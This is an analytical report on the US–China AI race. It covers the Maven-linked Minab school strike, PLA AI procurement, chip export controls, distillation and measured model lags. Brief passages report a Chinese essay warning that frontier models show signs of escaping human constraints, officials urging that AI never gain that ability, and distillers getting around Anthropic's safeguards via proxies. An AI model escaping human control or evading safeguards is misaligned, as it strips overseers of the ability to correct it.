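Early in the war, Iran also aimed drones and missiles at commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. Stanley concluded that America's adversaries can compete only by controlling "the means of AI production". The attacks are some evidence against the claim that rivals could not or would not stop a leader by force. But Iran was already at war, and attacking data centres in peacetime would be a much bigger decision.

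### The Minab school strike

On the first day of the war, two American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children, none older than 13.

Other counts differ, mostly because rescuers could not at first identify about 40% of the bodies. Iran's education ministry announced the next day that 149 students had died, and state media later gave a total of 168. In April, after detailed investigations, the local prosecutor lowered the total to 156, including an unborn child. Press reports have continued to use the older figures, with Military Times reporting at least 168 deaths, Klare more than 170 and Breaking Defense at least 175. Airwars' figure is the best supported because its researchers checked the names against independent sources.

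The school stood on land that was once part of an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base. Satellite images show that by 2017 it was walled off from the base and had its own entrances, and by 2018 it had a football pitch and play markings on the ground. An American analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The site was therefore entered into Maven as a military facility, and Maven recommended it as a target for the first day.

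Some officials and former officers blame people rather than AI. Unnamed officials told The New York Times in March that the cause was probably "human error in wartime". Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company and has no inside knowledge of the strike, thought the missile had almost certainly simply gone to the coordinates it was given. Palantir says that it is not responsible for the data its customers put into Maven, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

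The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry to the Los Angeles Times gave a longer list of causes. The administration had demanded an overwhelming first blow, which left less time to settle on targets. Some staff at Central Command relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why they thought it would. Hegseth had also cut the Pentagon's teams for preventing civilian harm by about 90%. Central Command's team went from ten people to one, and nobody from these teams reviewed the site.

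These accounts are more compatible than the public argument suggests. An old database entry explains why the school was on the list, while haste, staff cuts and automation bias, the habit of accepting a machine's answer without checking it, may explain why nobody took it off. Palantir seems to have recognised the problem, because it has since added a feature that rechecks the intelligence behind each target. A person familiar with the work says the feature has already found some anomalies.

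It is unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. The wrong entry had survived for years before anyone was in a hurry, and the officials themselves were unsure whether a civilian-harm review would have raised questions. Still, a faster system can leave less time to notice an old mistake before acting on it. Hegseth's demand that offices share their data might have brought the analyst's 2019 note to the people choosing targets, but his impatience with checks could make such a note easier to overlook. His strategy was only seven weeks old, however, and the time pressure in February came from a war plan, not from a race to build better AI.

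Much of the evidence is still secret. The inquiry began in March and was nearly complete for months, but the Pentagon had not released its report when the Los Angeles Times described it in September. The public therefore cannot see what Maven displayed about the site, what part, if any, a language model played in recommending it, or how long anyone looked at it before approving the strike. Most of what is known comes from officials speaking anonymously. Also in September, a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the attack was a war crime. It said the American failure to verify the target "went beyond negligence". The United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

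### How much was due to AI?

The record from Iran is good evidence that a military can use AI at great speed and on a large scale. Maven had more than 50,000 users by May and more than 100,000 by September, according to *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026). These people used it for their work in a war, which is stronger evidence than any laboratory demonstration. The opening strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Craig Jones, who studies war at Newcastle University, told Fortune (2026) that it would have been "impossible, or almost impossible" to carry them out in the same way without AI.

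Jones may well be right about the pace, but nobody can measure how much Maven contributed to it, because the same forces never attacked the same country without it. The number of targets struck also depends on how many missiles and aircraft are within range, how well they get past air defences, and how much intelligence analysts have gathered over the years. Israel was fighting alongside the United States. The administration had also asked for an overwhelming assault, so planners would have tried to hit an unusual number of targets with any software. The exercises with 20 people come closer to a fair comparison, but they measure savings in staff, not success against an enemy who is shooting back.

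A count of targets is also a poor measure of success, since it includes the Minab school. The Pentagon has published no error rate for the campaign, but if even one target in a hundred were wrong, 13,000 would include 130 mistakes. When Breaking Defense asked for specific examples of what Maven had achieved in the war, the Pentagon declined to give any. The public evidence doesn't justify as much confidence as Stanley showed in telling Congress that the question was no longer whether AI-enabled warfare works, only how to extend it to three million users.

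The war also exposed limits that faster targeting does not remove. Stanley said it had highlighted the need for a better view of the munitions inventory, according to ExecutiveGov. American planners had looked for strikes that would paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, but Iran still fired at data centres in two neighbouring countries. The war seems to strengthen the first claim in the argument for racing, that better AI brings large military gains. It gives little support to the second claim, that those gains could overpower a nuclear-armed rival, because the campaign failed to prevent retaliation by a country that had no nuclear weapons and was far weaker than the United States.

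A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations panel thought the campaign had shown foreign militaries how useful these systems can be to a major power. Other governments may want their own even without knowing how much of the result was due to AI.

### The new "Super Intelligence" bodies

In October 2026 President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force of officials rather than a branch of the military, and put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of it. It is meant to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the United States in the lead. Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move* reports that it has 120 days to describe the technology's risks and opportunities. Clayton, a former Wall Street lawyer with no background in the technology industry, accepts the case for racing. "The risk of not being first is high," he said in an interview relayed by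 Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026). Much like Aschenbrenner, he argued that being first would leave the country better able to deal with AI's dangers.

The Pentagon changed the name of Stanley's organisation from the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office to the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office*. The office still runs Maven and GenAI.mil, and its programmes and contracts continue as before. The change only follows the president's September order on terminology. Neither the Pentagon nor anyone else has built a superintelligence in the technical sense.

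The name could still cause trouble abroad. Stanley announced that the office would use "sovereign Super Intelligence to ensure decisive military superiority across every domain". A foreign intelligence service has to consider that he may mean this literally, even if an American official knows that it refers to Maven, chatbots and rebranding.

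## China's military AI, rival coalitions, and what each side believes

American analysts also have trouble understanding China's military AI, because Chinese leaders describe it in general terms and keep much of the detail secret. In July 2026, President Xi Jinping told the Politburo that the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, should "gradually build an intelligent military system" (Varma, 2026, *Enhance use of AI to develop intelligent military*). The PLA has also published thousands of purchasing notices, which are much more specific.

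### What the Chinese military wants to buy

In *China's Military AI Wish List*, Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests for bids that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They selected the requests from a larger set of documents using keyword searches and a language model, translated them with a model, and then read a large share themselves, checking the Chinese originals. The study focuses on command, communications, cyber operations, intelligence and targeting, and mostly leaves robots, vehicles and chips to later work.

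Many requests were for software to help commanders decide. The PLA wanted to predict unrest and political tension from news, social media and business data. It also wanted a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once across more than 200 miles. Such tools may appeal to the PLA partly because it has little trust in its own officers' judgement. Probasco and colleagues worry that relying too heavily on the software could lead to miscalculation in a crisis. They add that Washington may need new ways to signal to Beijing if Beijing uses software to help interpret those signals.

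Most of the targeting requests were for help finding, identifying and tracking targets. The PLA repeatedly asked for help detecting submarines, following ships and working out the orbits of satellites, all areas in which US forces are strong. Submarines matter to the wider argument because they carry part of America's secure second-strike force, but requests for better sonar software don't show that the PLA is close to being able to find every submarine.

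Some requests had little to do with battle. One was for a "deepfake" system that would gather real video, audio and text in at least ten languages and use them to produce fakes. Another was for portable deepfake equipment to use in Tibet.

Most of the budgets were small, many deadlines were only three to six months away, and none of the requests was for a major weapons system. The PLA seems to be trying many cheap ideas and expecting some to fail. Hegseth wants the Pentagon to experiment in much the same way, so each military could cite the other's haste to justify its own.

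A request shows what somebody in the PLA wanted, not whether a supplier delivered it or whether it worked. Probasco and colleagues say they cannot measure adoption. They also did not count the requests by type, because many were too vague or covered several tasks, so the study cannot show how much of the effort goes into finding submarines, for example. Classified purchases are missing. The PLA probably publishes these notices partly to reach companies that have never worked for it, which would tilt the collection towards commercial software. The requests are no longer online and the study does not cite them individually, so outsiders would find it hard to check its interpretations.

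A patent does not prove that a product exists. Reuters reporters who studied Chinese patents and tenders could not establish whether all the products described in them existed, according to Taipei Times (2025).

Exercises are better evidence that the PLA uses AI. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission reported in November 2026 that the PLA's exercises that year had included AI that recognises targets and divides them among weapons. China also displayed an AI-enabled drone swarm called Atlas and a large drone, Jiutian, that can launch swarms of smaller ones. SANA's *الجيش الصيني ورقائق إنفيديا الأمريكية*, which summarises the commission's findings, adds that Chinese researchers consider a shortage of varied, real-world data an obstacle to improving uncrewed systems. Russia could help, since its drones' performance in Ukraine may offer lessons for Chinese equipment. The United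 States has data from two decades of its own wars, but China has not fought a major war since it invaded Vietnam in 1979 and has no record comparable to the one from Iran.

### How civilian AI reaches the PLA

Chinese state-owned arms companies have struggled to develop military AI, so Beijing encourages the PLA to also buy from civilian companies and universities, a policy called military-civil fusion. In *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025) found 2,857 public notices of AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024. The contracts went to 1,560 organisations, and they studied the 338 that had won at least two.

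Nearly three-quarters of these were companies that reported no state ownership, and most of them were young. Together they won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. But 11 of the 15 biggest winners were older suppliers, either state-owned companies or institutes with ties to the defence sector. Some of the apparently private companies almost certainly have hidden or informal links to the state.

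The 2,090 notices with a price add up to a modest $535.5 million, or about $256,000 each. A 2020 Georgetown estimate put the PLA's spending on AI at more than $1.6 billion a year, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*. If that estimate is still roughly right, the public notices cover perhaps a sixth of the total.

Universities also take part. Shanghai Jiao Tong University, a civilian institution, won 14 of these contracts in two years, according to OODA Loop's *China Is Using the Private Sector to Advance Military AI*, which summarizes a Wall Street Journal investigation. The university's work included tracking fast-moving targets and helping to build a "kill web" at sea.

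Chinese forces are also adopting the language models that civilians use. McFaul and Bresnick, in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, describe a PLA unit that wanted a DeepSeek model for translating, comparing images and analyzing flight paths. Another wanted to connect DeepSeek to a training ground for cyberattacks. Because anyone can download and run open-weight models, as many of these are, the PLA can benefit from a commercial advance without paying for the research behind it.

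China can benefit from American advances too. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to train AI for defence. Distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one, passes on part of the stronger model's ability.

This makes the economic race harder to separate from the military one. The Pentagon also relies on commercial models, but its dispute with Anthropic shows that a supplier may object to how its models are used. A company that publishes its models' weights has much less control over their use. Probasco and colleagues warn that having the best AI companies does not guarantee that the US military will use AI better than the PLA.

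### AI in Chinese weapons research

There is much less evidence about weapons design in China than in the United States, and it comes mainly from purchases and journal papers. The China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's main nuclear weapons institute, has been on a US export blacklist since 1997. It still bought advanced American chips at least a dozen times between 2020 and early 2023, according to *China’s Top Nuclear-Weapons Lab Used American Computer Chips Decades After Ban* (Lin and Strumpf, 2023). Units that simulate nuclear explosions were also among the military buyers seeking Nvidia chips, according to The New York Times' *Chinese Military Sought Nvidia Chips for Years, Report Says*. These chips can run ordinary physics calculations as well as AI, so the purchases do not show which use the institutes intended.

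The academy is also expanding its facilities for inertial fusion experiments (Goodrich, 2026), the kind Livermore does at its National Ignition Facility. In principle, this could give Chinese designers a data loop like the one American laboratories are trying to create.

Outside nuclear weapons, the best example is a Shanghai Jiao Tong contract for AI that rapidly generates designs for underwater drones. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory requested 16 Nvidia H100 chips to use with DeepSeek and Alibaba models. The stated purpose was to model electromagnetic and infrared characteristics, which probably means how objects appear to radar and heat sensors. In 2024, researchers in Dalian and Beijing reported that a small Nvidia computer improved the performance of a scramjet, a type of engine for hypersonic weapons, according to Shephard Media's *China turns to US-made AI chips to boost hypersonic weapon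 performance*.

Chinese scientists have also worked on AI for arms control. As part of a scheme to verify warheads with a neural network, they simulated millions of nuclear components, some containing weapons-grade uranium and others disguised fakes. The Star's *China unveils world’s first AI nuke inspector* (2025) reports that the scheme also uses cryptography to limit what an inspector learns.

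None of this includes a measured speed-up like the one Sandia claims for Aires Tide. It shows that Chinese weapons researchers want to use AI, but gives little indication of how much they have gained from it. American planners therefore have to guess, and may well assume that the gains are large.

### Chips, allies and export controls

The American side of the race is a coalition. Taiwan makes most of the world's most advanced chips, the Netherlands makes the machines that print them, and South Korea shares production of high-speed memory with the United States. Washington also lets its allies acquire finished military systems. NATO announced in April 2025 that it had bought its own version of Maven.

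The United States tries to keep the best chips from China, which has far less computing power than it does. Export controls have made these chips harder for the PLA to get but haven't cut off its supply. Costello (2026), in *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, traced a network of 374 companies through more than 3,800 Chinese procurement records. Military buyers used shell companies and rented computing power, and sellers often hid American chips inside servers described as domestic. Between 2019 and 2025, PLA units and academies asked for specific chip models 540 times, and nearly half of these requests were for Nvidia's A100 and A800, according to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*.

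Nvidia replies that the numbers are tiny, since an advanced AI system usually needs at least 100,000 chips (Tom's Hardware, *Chinese military has been acquiring Nvidia chips even post Washington export controls*). This is a good answer to the worry that the PLA will train its own frontier model, but a laboratory can do useful work with 16 chips and a model somebody else has trained. If the PLA gets its models from commercial companies, those companies' chips matter more than its own. Reuters has found Chinese computing projects worth over $3 billion that use restricted Nvidia chips, according to Ta Nea's *Κίνα* (2026).

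On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department tried to close some of these gaps. Overseas data centres that serve companies in China must now identify who is using their chips. The department also added licensing requirements for shipments to several countries, including Malaysia, Singapore and Brazil, SANA reports. Yet in December 2025 President Trump had allowed Nvidia to sell China its second-best chip, the H200, in return for a share of the revenue. Rendall and colleagues see such exceptions as a sign that the US government has not consistently acted as if it were in a race.

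China has proposed its own AI export controls in a draft that its commerce ministry published on 16 October 2026. The draft would restrict 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), it would cover restricted models that a company installs abroad, but not access through a website or app. It would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. The ministry says that most AI technology could still be exported freely and that one aim is to prevent misuse.

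Export controls can strengthen a coalition by slowing its rival and by giving members a reason to stay, because members get chips that outsiders cannot buy. McFaul and Bresnick make a reasonable case that more American computing power would help the PLA, whether it bought the chips itself or used models that Chinese companies had trained on them. But members lose sales, and countries that now need extra licences may look for another supplier.

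The same measures look alarming from China's side, and each government can become more suspicious of the other even if both are honest about their motives. A Chinese official who had read Amodei's essay could easily see the chip controls as the first step of his "entente" plan, even if the American official who wrote them only wanted to keep chips out of missiles. China's obvious response is to build a separate chip industry, and many PLA notices already require domestic technology. American analysts can then take this search for self-sufficiency as preparation for a conflict. The Chinese draft also gives Washington a new reason to think that Beijing regards its models as strategic assets.

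### Who is racing to superintelligence?

Both governments clearly want better military AI. It is less clear that both are trying to build superintelligence before the other does.

Trump talks about winning the AI race more than any other leader, but he seems unsure about superintelligence itself. In November 2026, just after meeting Xi, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super" (jacquesthibs, 2026, *Trump on superintelligence*). He also said that he and Xi had agreed on "joint guardrails". Most of the official American programmes described so far concern using AI that exists or will exist soon. The clearest exception, the "Manhattan Project-like program" for AGI, is a proposal from an advisory commission.

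*AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, February 2026), a study for OpenAI based on interviews with senior national security experts and leaders, suggests a similar lack of conviction in that field. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or that they knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force general, said decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it cannot add four-digit numbers. Another interviewee attributed the problem to a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information.

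Many of the interviewees thought that adoption would decide how much AI helped a military. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an armed force that cannot absorb the technology to someone at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. If he is right, a country could build the best model and gain little from it for years, which would make a lead in AI much less frightening. OpenAI's own researchers gave more weight to what future AI might do. They ask readers to imagine that by 2030 AI makes progress in undersea sensing ten times faster, so that by 2040 the field has made a century's worth of progress and submarines are much easier to find. The interviews show how such people reason, but they are not a representative survey, and OpenAI has an interest in persuading governments that AI matters.

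Chinese official writing presents AI as both a field of competition and a danger. In May 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an article by the head of a government research academy that treats AI as a strategic question and discusses the "competitive landscape" (Yu (2026), in *准确把握人工智能发展前沿与竞争格局*). In mid-November the journal published an essay warning that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment considers this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

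As jacquesthibs points out, the essay does not call for slowing down, and some may read it as the journal's view rather than a change of policy. The meaning of the key phrase is also uncertain, since some Chinese readers take it more loosely to mean "intelligence burst".

Li Meng, a former vice-minister of science and technology, gave a similar warning before the November essay. In March 2026 he told a forum in Beijing that humanity must firmly prevent AI from gaining the ability to escape its control, according to CDRF's *人工智能治理* (2026). *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) notes that China's official AI safety framework says AI may begin to accelerate its own development. In an interview with People's Daily (2026), the researcher Zeng Yi warned against an AI "arms race" and said it would be better to slow down a little and get safety right. His interviewer complained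 that some developed countries were pushing ahead at full speed. Readers of the Party's main newspaper, like Americans, thus hear about a reckless foreign competitor.

Chinese companies are more openly ambitious. In September 2025 Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, presented a roadmap that treats AGI as a starting point and superintelligence as the goal, with AI improving itself in the final stage. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called self-improving AI "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs thinks Chinese companies now expect AGI but mostly do not expect superintelligence. Wu's speech is a counterexample, though he was also promoting a business that sells computing power.

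Rendall and colleagues conclude that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. They do not find the public statements or behaviour they would expect from a country in such a race, and they see much less secrecy than there was during the nuclear arms race. Their conclusion seems right about the government, based on the public evidence. It is harder to tell whether Chinese companies are racing, and the government could later take over a company's programme even if it is not racing now.

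In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. More than half saw at least an even chance that technological progress would become more than ten times faster within five years of that point. Many forecasters have since predicted earlier dates. The argument for racing depends on one country being able to keep such progress to itself, and the survey did not establish whether that is possible.

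Americans do not seem to want faster AI development. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64% of US adults, including majorities of both parties, said AI was developing too fast, and 8% said too slowly. But the question was about AI in general, and people who want it to slow down might still want the United States to stay ahead of China.

### Does talk of a race create one?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the risks of AI, argues in work cited by Rendall and colleagues that the idea of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Some of these actors believe it, and others may be exaggerating. Technology companies have done much of the lobbying, and the idea is useful to them because it makes regulation look like it would help a rival. If American policy treats the race as real, Beijing may feel that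 it has to join.

Groups with special access to information and an interest in an arms build-up have exaggerated foreign threats before, as in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s. In urging Congress to approve $1.5 trillion for the military, Trump has said that China is spending more than $4 trillion, including subsidies. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute puts China's 2025 spending at $336 billion, about a twelfth of that, and US spending at $954 billion. China's build-up is real, though. A US consultancy cited by CBS News estimates that China spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, $6 billion more than the Pentagon did.

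Warnings about AI can also be used as a pretext for escalating the rivalry with Beijing. Alex Krasodomski of Chatham House, a British think tank, wants people to take Anthropic's warnings seriously without using them that way (Krasodomski (2026), in *Is AI really getting out of control?*).

The main reply is that a rival's denial proves little, because a state that was racing would have reason to deny it. China says it opposes weapons in space, for instance, but it has shown that it can destroy satellites, and the PLA has asked for algorithms to track them. American denials deserve the same suspicion. Brandon Williams says the United States is not in an arms race, even though his agency is working on new nuclear weapons. China might also be holding back only because it lacks chips, in which case its restraint could end when the shortage does.

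This reply is reasonable, but if a boast shows that China is racing and a denial shows that it is hiding the fact, nothing Beijing says could reassure Washington. Actions are better evidence when faking them would require a sacrifice. A government that expected superintelligence to decide the balance of power would probably concentrate its chips in one or two projects, restrict what its researchers publish and stop its companies from giving away their best models. China's October draft would give officials more power over exports, but it would also make open-source releases easier to license than other exports. That is hard to reconcile with a belief that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the others.

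## Measurements of the lead and of how long it lasts

The third claim in the argument for racing is that a lead would last long enough for its holder to use it. Chinese companies publish the weights of most of their best models, so anyone can test them and estimate how far they trail the American ones. Current estimates of the American lead range from about three to ten months. Much of the disagreement is about what to measure, and none of the tests can cover models that companies have built but not released.

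### How far behind are the followers?

HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？* explains how Sebastian Raschka, an engineer who tracks open-weight models, measures their lag behind closed models. For each open-weight model, he finds the earliest publicly available closed model that scored at least as well on the same tests. The lag is the time between the closed model's release and the publication of the open model's weights. He uses one fixed version of the Artificial Analysis index because the testing firm often changes it.

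Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, matched a Claude model released 64 days earlier. By 3 December 2026 the lag had grown to 93 days, because no open-weight model had beaten Kimi's score in the month since its release. A lag measured this way grows by a day every day until the follower releases something better, so two careful estimates can differ by a month because they were made at different times.

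Others have made similar comparisons with different tests. At the research group Epoch AI, Edwards and Emberson (2026) compared general ability in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, and Barry compared hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Britain's AI Security Institute also tested hacking in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, separates tests with public questions from tests with secret ones. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* reports an Epoch comparison of Chinese and American models.

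Two other figures often cited in the debate are not lengths of time. One is from Stanford's AI Index, which MeriTalk's *US-China AI Model Gap Narrows as US Leads in Data Centers* (2026) summarises. The other is Epoch's comparison of two data centres, which Xataka's *China tiene la energía, pero no los chips* reports.

| Comparison | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model and public closed models, December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka, in HeadTopics |
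| Open and closed models, general ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months | Edwards and Emberson |
| Open and closed models, hacking, October 2026 | 6–7 months | Barry |
| Open and closed models, hacking, slightly older models | 4–7 months | AISI |
| Open and closed models, public tests | 4–6 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
| Open and closed models, private tests | 8–10 months | *How far behind are open models?* |
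| Chinese and US models, long-run average | 7 months | Epoch, in ChinaTalk |
| Chinese and US models, Arena leaderboard, March 2026 | 2.7% | Stanford, in MeriTalk |
| Huawei's Horinger data centre and Colossus 2 in Tennessee | 7% of the capacity | Epoch, in Xataka |

The measured gap roughly doubles when the test questions are kept secret. Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment* reports that Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher who found this pattern, thinks Chinese laboratories "teach to the test", possibly without meaning to. A US government study in May found a gap similar to his. If the private tests are more accurate, the smaller figures partly reflect familiarity with the test questions. The gap also depends on the skill tested. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of about seven months in reasoning about photographs of half-assembled furniture, similar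 to the lag in hacking.

The 2.7% gap looks tiny mostly because of the scale. Arena shows people two anonymous answers, asks which they prefer, and turns the votes into ratings. *United States vs China* (Heffernan, 2026) gives the best American model's rating as 1,503 and the best Chinese model's as 1,464. As with chess ratings, only the difference between the two is meaningful, and 39 points implies that people would prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. Adding 1,000 points to every rating would leave that prediction unchanged but reduce the gap to 1.6%. The lead on Arena has certainly shrunk, since *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* (Elbaum, 2026) puts it at 17% in 2023. But a small difference in what users like is very weak evidence about military capability.

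Measuring a lag in months also has a weakness, as *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) explains. It shows how long ago the leader passed the follower's current level, but not how far the leader has advanced since. In June the Chinese model GLM-5.2 matched an American model from 3.4 months earlier, but it scored 51 while the best American model scored 60. If research speeds up, a leader could advance much further in the same 3.4 months.

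Models that nobody outside a company has tested are a bigger problem. OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their strongest models to themselves for months, while Chinese laboratories seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to the American lead for this reason, but that figure is a personal estimate. If a company kept secret a model that was a year ahead, no figure in the table would change. The public therefore doesn't know the true lead, and neither do rival governments unless they have very good spies.

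### Why 16 times the computing power buys so little

Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the Horinger site, one of China's largest AI data centres, has a capacity of about 81,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a common unit. Epoch counted and measured the site's cooling equipment in satellite images, worked out how much heat it could remove and therefore how much power the site could use, and then estimated the number of chips from Huawei's sales.

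Comparisons that cover more than one site are just as lopsided. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimates that the top US laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the top Chinese ones, even counting what the Chinese rent abroad. Chips are a bigger problem for China than electricity. Nvidia's newest chips do about 2.5 times as much work per unit of power as Huawei's, so a data centre using Huawei's chips would have about 40% of the capacity of one using Nvidia's with the same power supply.

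Huawei also struggles to get high-speed memory. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028, but its advantage in computing per gigabyte to grow from nearly threefold to ninefold. Multiplying the two ratios would put Huawei's computing output at roughly 0.5% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 1% in 2028.

Each step in AI ability takes several times as much computing power as the last, so even a large American advantage in computing power produces only a modest lead. The Institute for Progress calculates that a 16-fold advantage should give a lead of about 13 months, according to ChinaTalk. Sixteen is four doublings, so if each adds the same amount of time, doubling the American advantage again would add only a little over three months. Tighter controls on chips could still matter a great deal if AI research comes to depend on running huge numbers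 of AI agents.

### How followers catch up

The measured lead is about half of those 13 months, and the Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers. The leader had to acquire the skills behind those answers largely by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task repeatedly and learns from its successes. A follower that trains on the answers can skip many of the failed attempts. Reinforcement learning now takes more than half of American firms' computing power, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

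In one experiment, a small DeepSeek model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6% to 45.8% after it trained on 800,000 examples from the company's most powerful model. Matching a frontier model takes far more data. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese firms had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months. The estimate that distillation shortens the gap by 6.5 months is rough because it relies on a few experiments like DeepSeek's. However, Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation.

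American companies are trying to stop this by hiding their models' full reasoning and looking for accounts that seem to be harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests a 90–99% cut in the data that distillers collect, but it expects them to find ways around its safeguards. Resellers already offer Claude to Chinese users through foreign proxies. Programming is especially hard to protect because the model's edits and test runs usually take place on the customer's own machine, where the customer can record them. This makes a lead harder to keep, since programming is also the skill that does most to speed up AI research.

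ChinaTalk compares the followers to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader, because they benefit from the leader's work in other ways besides distillation. Specialised training data gets cheaper a few months after the leaders have paid full price for it. Companies publish methods, and staff share information at parties. Spies may also steal a finished model, which could erase a lead in a day.

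Hiring can spread the same knowledge. More than half of the world's top AI researchers are of Chinese origin, and 80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* notes that more of them are staying in China to work. Far fewer researchers and developers now move to the United States than a few years ago, according to MeriTalk.

Overtaking the leader is still hard. Zhang Yiming, the founder of ByteDance, told his staff in July that the company would not use distillation, because it could narrow the gap but would hardly let them surpass the frontier. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind as a result. Since 2024, the major open-weight models in Raschka's data have mostly appeared two to six months after the closed ones, with no obvious trend. The leaders have kept a small lead for a long time, which gives some support to the third claim, but they have not turned it into a large one.

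Secrecy might change that, because a company that used its best model only internally would give distillers nothing to copy, though it would also lose the customers who pay for its chips. Elbaum wants a compromise in which the Pentagon gets a period of exclusive access before each public release. ChinaTalk suggests that if American companies held their models back for six more months, Chinese companies would lose about six months of new material to learn from. The gap between the American and Chinese models on sale might hardly change, while the lead held by unreleased American models could grow.

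### AI that speeds up AI research

The leader could also widen its lead if its AI made its research much faster. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. People supervised the work. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias in those ratings would also bias the estimate.

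OpenAI instead measures the share of assigned tasks that its agents complete without help. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) estimates that this share was 46% in October, up from 23% in March, for tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers choose which tasks to assign, so the agents might do worse on the work that people kept for themselves.

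Agents still need more help with longer tasks. OpenAI reported in September that more than half of the successful tasks that took agents four to eight hours had required at least one human intervention, according to Fortune (2026). Even so, OpenAI's research organisation logs 3.1 agent-workdays for every eight hours of human work, and as recently as June the agents were doing less than the people, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that, at difficult points in real research sessions, Claude's choice of the next step matched the human researcher's judgement 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% five months earlier.

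These figures measure how much work AI does, not how much sooner the next model arrives. Research speed is a more useful measure. For the same month as the 26% estimate, Anthropic said in its risk report that AI was making its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

Amdahl's law, a rule from computing, shows why the gain might be modest. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the other 74% took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. For research to be five times as fast, at most 20% of the work could stay at its old speed. The Decoder reports that human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic. Experiments also need computing power, which adding more agents does not provide. However, the share of work that AI leads rose from almost nothing to a quarter in six months,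 so a large speed-up could arrive fairly soon if the remaining bottlenecks are also removed.

### An example with a six-month lead

Suppose one country is six months ahead, with progress measured in months of research at normal speed. The leader starts at 6 and the follower at 0. If both continue at normal speed, a year later they are at 18 and 12, so the gap is still six months.

If AI makes the leader's research five times as fast while the follower continues as before, the leader does 60 months' worth of research in a year and reaches 66. The follower reaches 12, so the gap is 54 months. The table adds two cases in which the follower also speeds up. Its last column gives the lag as Raschka would measure it, which is how long ago the leader was where the follower is now.

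| Who does research at five times normal speed? | Leader after a year | Follower after a year | Gap in months of normal research | Lag in calendar months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 18 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Only the leader | 66 | 12 | 54 | 10.8 |
| The leader at once, the follower six months later | 66 | 36 | 30 | 6 |
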